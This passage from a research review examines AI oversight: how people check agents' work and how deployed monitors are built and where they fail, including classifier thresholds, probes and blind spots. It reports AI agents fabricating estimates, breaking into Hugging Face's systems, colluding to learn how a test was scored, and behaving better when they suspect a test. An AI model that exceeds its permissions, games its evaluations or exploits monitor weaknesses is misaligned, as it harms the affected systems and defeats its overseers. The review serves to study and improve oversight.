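Models trained this way also solve fewer problems than models trained only to be correct, a drawback known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. This seems reasonable for maths, since a valid solution is valid whoever wrote it. It would be riskier for an agent's account of its motives, because the translator could give clear reasons that the agent never had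 in mind.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to review than a single answer because the error could be in any of its steps or in something it never did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

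In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent made up an estimate because it couldn't find the youth price, and only three of those six participants noticed. Participants could view the agent's record of its steps throughout, but they found it long and repetitive.

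The second study compared three kinds of summary. In each case, participants could click through to screenshots and to the full record.

| Summary | Right about incorrect answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

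Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

The third study was a better comparison. It tested an interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 errors with each. The difference came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the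 ordinary interface.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 without it. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few people. The green ticks are a plausible reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent's record listed it as met, even when it wasn't. The links led to real evidence, but the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes, which could reassure people.

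Showing a model's steps can help people find errors in those steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for the mistake in a model's written solution. They found the exact step 85.2% of the time when the solution appeared as an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. A graph of the aquarium calculation wouldn't show that the youth price was a guess unless the agent had recorded that it was guessing.

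#### Errors that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

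Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. They readily identified errors when a check failed and a comment explained the problem. A passing check is also a flag, and participants took it to mean more than it did, as people might with the invoicing agent's "All tests pass."

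People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on successful tasks (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 across all participants), although some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

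### What this means for people who review alerts

Few experiments have directly tested how people review a monitor's alerts or an auditor's report. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise agents, notes that research on human oversight has mostly been about conventional AI. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) provides a benchmark for tools that point users to the agent decisions most in need of checking, but these tools help only if users then judge those decisions correctly.

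The fact-checking studies probably apply best to claims about what a transcript contains. A quoted line from a test file helps a reviewer check "the agent changed the expected total" much as a Wikipedia passage helps a reader check a claim about Neptune's moons. So it is reasonable to expect alert reviewers to do better when they can see the quoted line, and to be misled by a confident rationale when the monitor is wrong.

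However, alerts are wrong much more often than the advice in these experiments. In the earlier example of a monitor looking for rare misconduct, only about 8% of flags were correct. If reviewers behaved like the participants in the study by Si and colleagues, they would judge about 39% of those flags correctly with a written explanation and 56% with passages of evidence. Real reviewers would soon learn that most flags are false and start dismissing them. If they dismissed every flag, they would be right about 92% of the time but miss every real case.

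In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, attention may have faded quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, but the result could matter for alert reviewers, who may go through dozens of harmless transcripts between real cases. Feedback may help. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice could also explain the improvement. Alert reviewers often can't get such feedback, because nobody knows which of the transcripts they dismissed were bad.

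Claims about motives or internal computation are harder to check. Quoting the invoicing agent's reasoning doesn't settle what it knew about the test, and a reader of NLA text has no source passage to check it against. Fok and Weld's argument suggests that such text won't improve on-the-spot decisions, but they limit it to decisions about individual cases, which excludes debugging and auditing. An auditor with access to the model can test an unconfirmed reason, while a reviewer with 20 minutes and a queue of alerts has to decide whether to believe it without testing it.

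## Evidence from deployed monitors and investigations

Some developers now give people fewer decisions to review by letting software make most of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but users evidently looked harder at Claude's plans, since they rejected 39% of the ones it showed them for approval.

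To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier built on a language model blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is large enough to be good evidence against relying on a prompt that people see dozens of times a day.

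### Blocking an agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides:

1. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, a language model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides.

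Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Followed by written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Written reasoning cut the false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40, but it also missed more of the dangerous actions. Some increase in misses was likely, because the reasoning step can clear actions that the quick answer flagged but can't catch those that the quick answer passed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission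 to overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether a vague request covers a command takes judgement, whereas the command's effect is fairly easy to establish from the command itself.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

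The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out partly so that an agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, and found that including them made the classifier worse at catching overreach. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. But an overeager agent isn't hiding anything, and will usually argue sincerely for going ahead, which is more likely to reassure a monitor than to alert it.

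A yes or no from Claude Code's classifier is enough to stop a command, but the classifier also gives the agent its reason. The agent usually then finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

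### Screening every conversation

A service with millions of users can't run a large language model over every conversation cheaply, so developers use a cheap score to decide which conversations get a more expensive check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

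final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the final score is too high, the system refuses. One high score can cut off a response, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd token from doing this.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system refused 0.05% of exchanges. The table compares this system with earlier versions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

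| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The saving is very large. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the two systems were equally secure, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

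Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe's score to decide when to consult a language model. The system allows requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one without further review. It consults the language model only when the score falls between the two, which happened for about 8% of requests in one version. A yes-or-no output from the probe wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show which cases were doubtful.

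This research informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets about cyberattacks, not from live traffic:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
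| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The improved probe uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, and combining it with Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error are wide.

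The probe isn't precise enough to be the only filter for what humans review. Flagging 0.7% of ordinary prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do little to reduce the success of deliberate, adaptive attacks.

### Choosing what people read

A monitor can usefully report more than a score when a person will make the decision. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence explaining the assessment. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

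At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tool flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 7% of the tool's flags would be correct. A priority score lets reviewers start with the worst cases, and they can check the accompanying sentence against the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the tool has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

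The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed. Asking a model to assess a conversation it has just taken part in is also risky, because a user who has persuaded Claude that a request is innocent may have persuaded the assessor too. Anthropic tried to avoid this danger by hiding the agent's prose from the auto mode classifier.

### Reading activations as text

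In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is understandable because, even for Claude Opus 4.6, about a third of the NLA's claims about themes in the source text were false. Blocking a response because of one such claim would often be a mistake.

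One reason to use these tools anyway is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. Lindsey notes that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision, and a score doesn't show either.

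#### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. NLA text indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, the figure was under 1%.

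The low rate in real conversations suggests that NLA text does not mention tests at random, since random mentions would appear there about as often as in benchmarks. But real conversations also differ from benchmarks in subject and format. Real coding sessions would have been a better comparison for SWE-bench, because they would have shown whether the NLA was responding to coding problems in general.

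Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings from the Opus 4.6 audit by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. These checks support the overall pattern but don't establish that Claude suspected a test in any particular transcript.

An earlier audit shows why an auditor would want to know when a model suspects a test. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from this suspicion, the model misbehaved up to 8–9% of the time under some settings. Steering in random directions had no such effect. The original result of zero was therefore too optimistic, although the steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thought that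 recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

NLA text also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Researchers could check this lead because people can read training data directly, which they can't do with a suspicion inside the model.

An NLA is too expensive to run on every activation. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so reading every token of a 20,000-token transcript would produce 10 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens written, the price used in the earlier example of monitoring costs, that would cost $50, while a language model could read the transcript once for 2 cents. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Reading just one activation from each would produce about 240 billion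 tokens and cost $1.2 million. An investigator therefore has to choose which activations to read, and a cheap score is a natural way to choose them.

#### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now chooses practical safety problems where it has an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. Henry quotes its judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of thought and agents working in complex environments.

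Five of the eight people who wrote the post also worked on the Gemini probes, which are a good example of the approach. When a probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, the researchers could see the failure, change the design and measure the improvement. An explanation is harder to check because it can seem insightful without being right.

This standard favours tools with countable results. Detection tasks have known answers, so probes do well by it. Finding the training data behind the language mix-up was a practical success too. But to judge NLAs as investigative tools, Anthropic would also need to record how often NLA text misled researchers.

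### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" if it had been running, and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

If that is right, the text contained a signal good enough to raise an alarm, and nobody was looking at it. However, OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what had happened. A monitor's value also depends on how many false alarms it would have raised in the same period, because a security team that gets dozens of alerts a day might not have acted on this one. The monitor OpenAI describes alerts people, so it would have prevented the break-in only if they had responded in time.

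OpenAI needed an account of the break-in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days on site with Redwood Research investigating it. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a message board that the agents had used. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

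The evidence for who communicated is stronger than the evidence for why. A message on the board shows that an agent communicated, whatever it intended. The evidence for motive comes largely from what the agents wrote, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. Agreement among hundreds of agents about their motives is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the agents had been talking to one another.

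METR also couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out most ways of testing an explanation. Investigators couldn't change the scoring instructions to see whether the agents behaved differently, or run the saved transcripts through the model again to recover its activations. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's, and argues that the model's internals could have been read but weren't. This is partly fair, but an NLA would have given investigators only unconfirmed leads about motive, and they would still have needed access to the model to test those leads.

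Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to security failures, including a misconfigured test environment that gave models access to the internet. A developer can confirm the misconfiguration by inspecting the environment, and can fix it directly. Anthropic also blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Those diagnoses are harder to confirm, but without them a developer might repair the environment and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

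### Estimating what monitors miss

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its primer on monitorability on 2 December 2026. AISI defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

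Published results don't fill this gap well. Nearly all the figures on deployed monitors come from the companies that built them, and these companies choose which systems and results to publish. They also use different definitions of harm and different test cases, which makes their monitors hard to compare. Reviewing flagged cases still doesn't reveal the cases a monitor missed.

Comparing two monitors is one way to estimate how many cases they both miss. Suppose monitor A finds 80 real cases, monitor B finds 60, and 48 are the same. A has found 80% of B's cases. If the two monitors miss cases independently, A has probably found about 80% of all cases, so there are about 100 in total. Together they have found 92, so about eight remain. But if both monitors tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher, and the comparison can't show this. A probe paired with a language model is better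 for this purpose than two language models reading the same text, because the probe and the model are less likely to miss the same cases.

Developers can also test monitors with planted cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret makes the improvement more believable, but the 7% applies only to attacks Apollo devised, not to what agents do in real use.

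*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies to test claims about monitors, including whether they cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect serious misbehaviour, and whether they can be trusted. Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own models. Coverage is easy to overlook because published detection rates apply only to the agents being monitored. A monitor that catches 95% of misconduct but covers 80% of a company's agents will catch 76% overall if misconduct is equally common everywhere, and less if it is concentrated among the agents the monitor doesn't cover.
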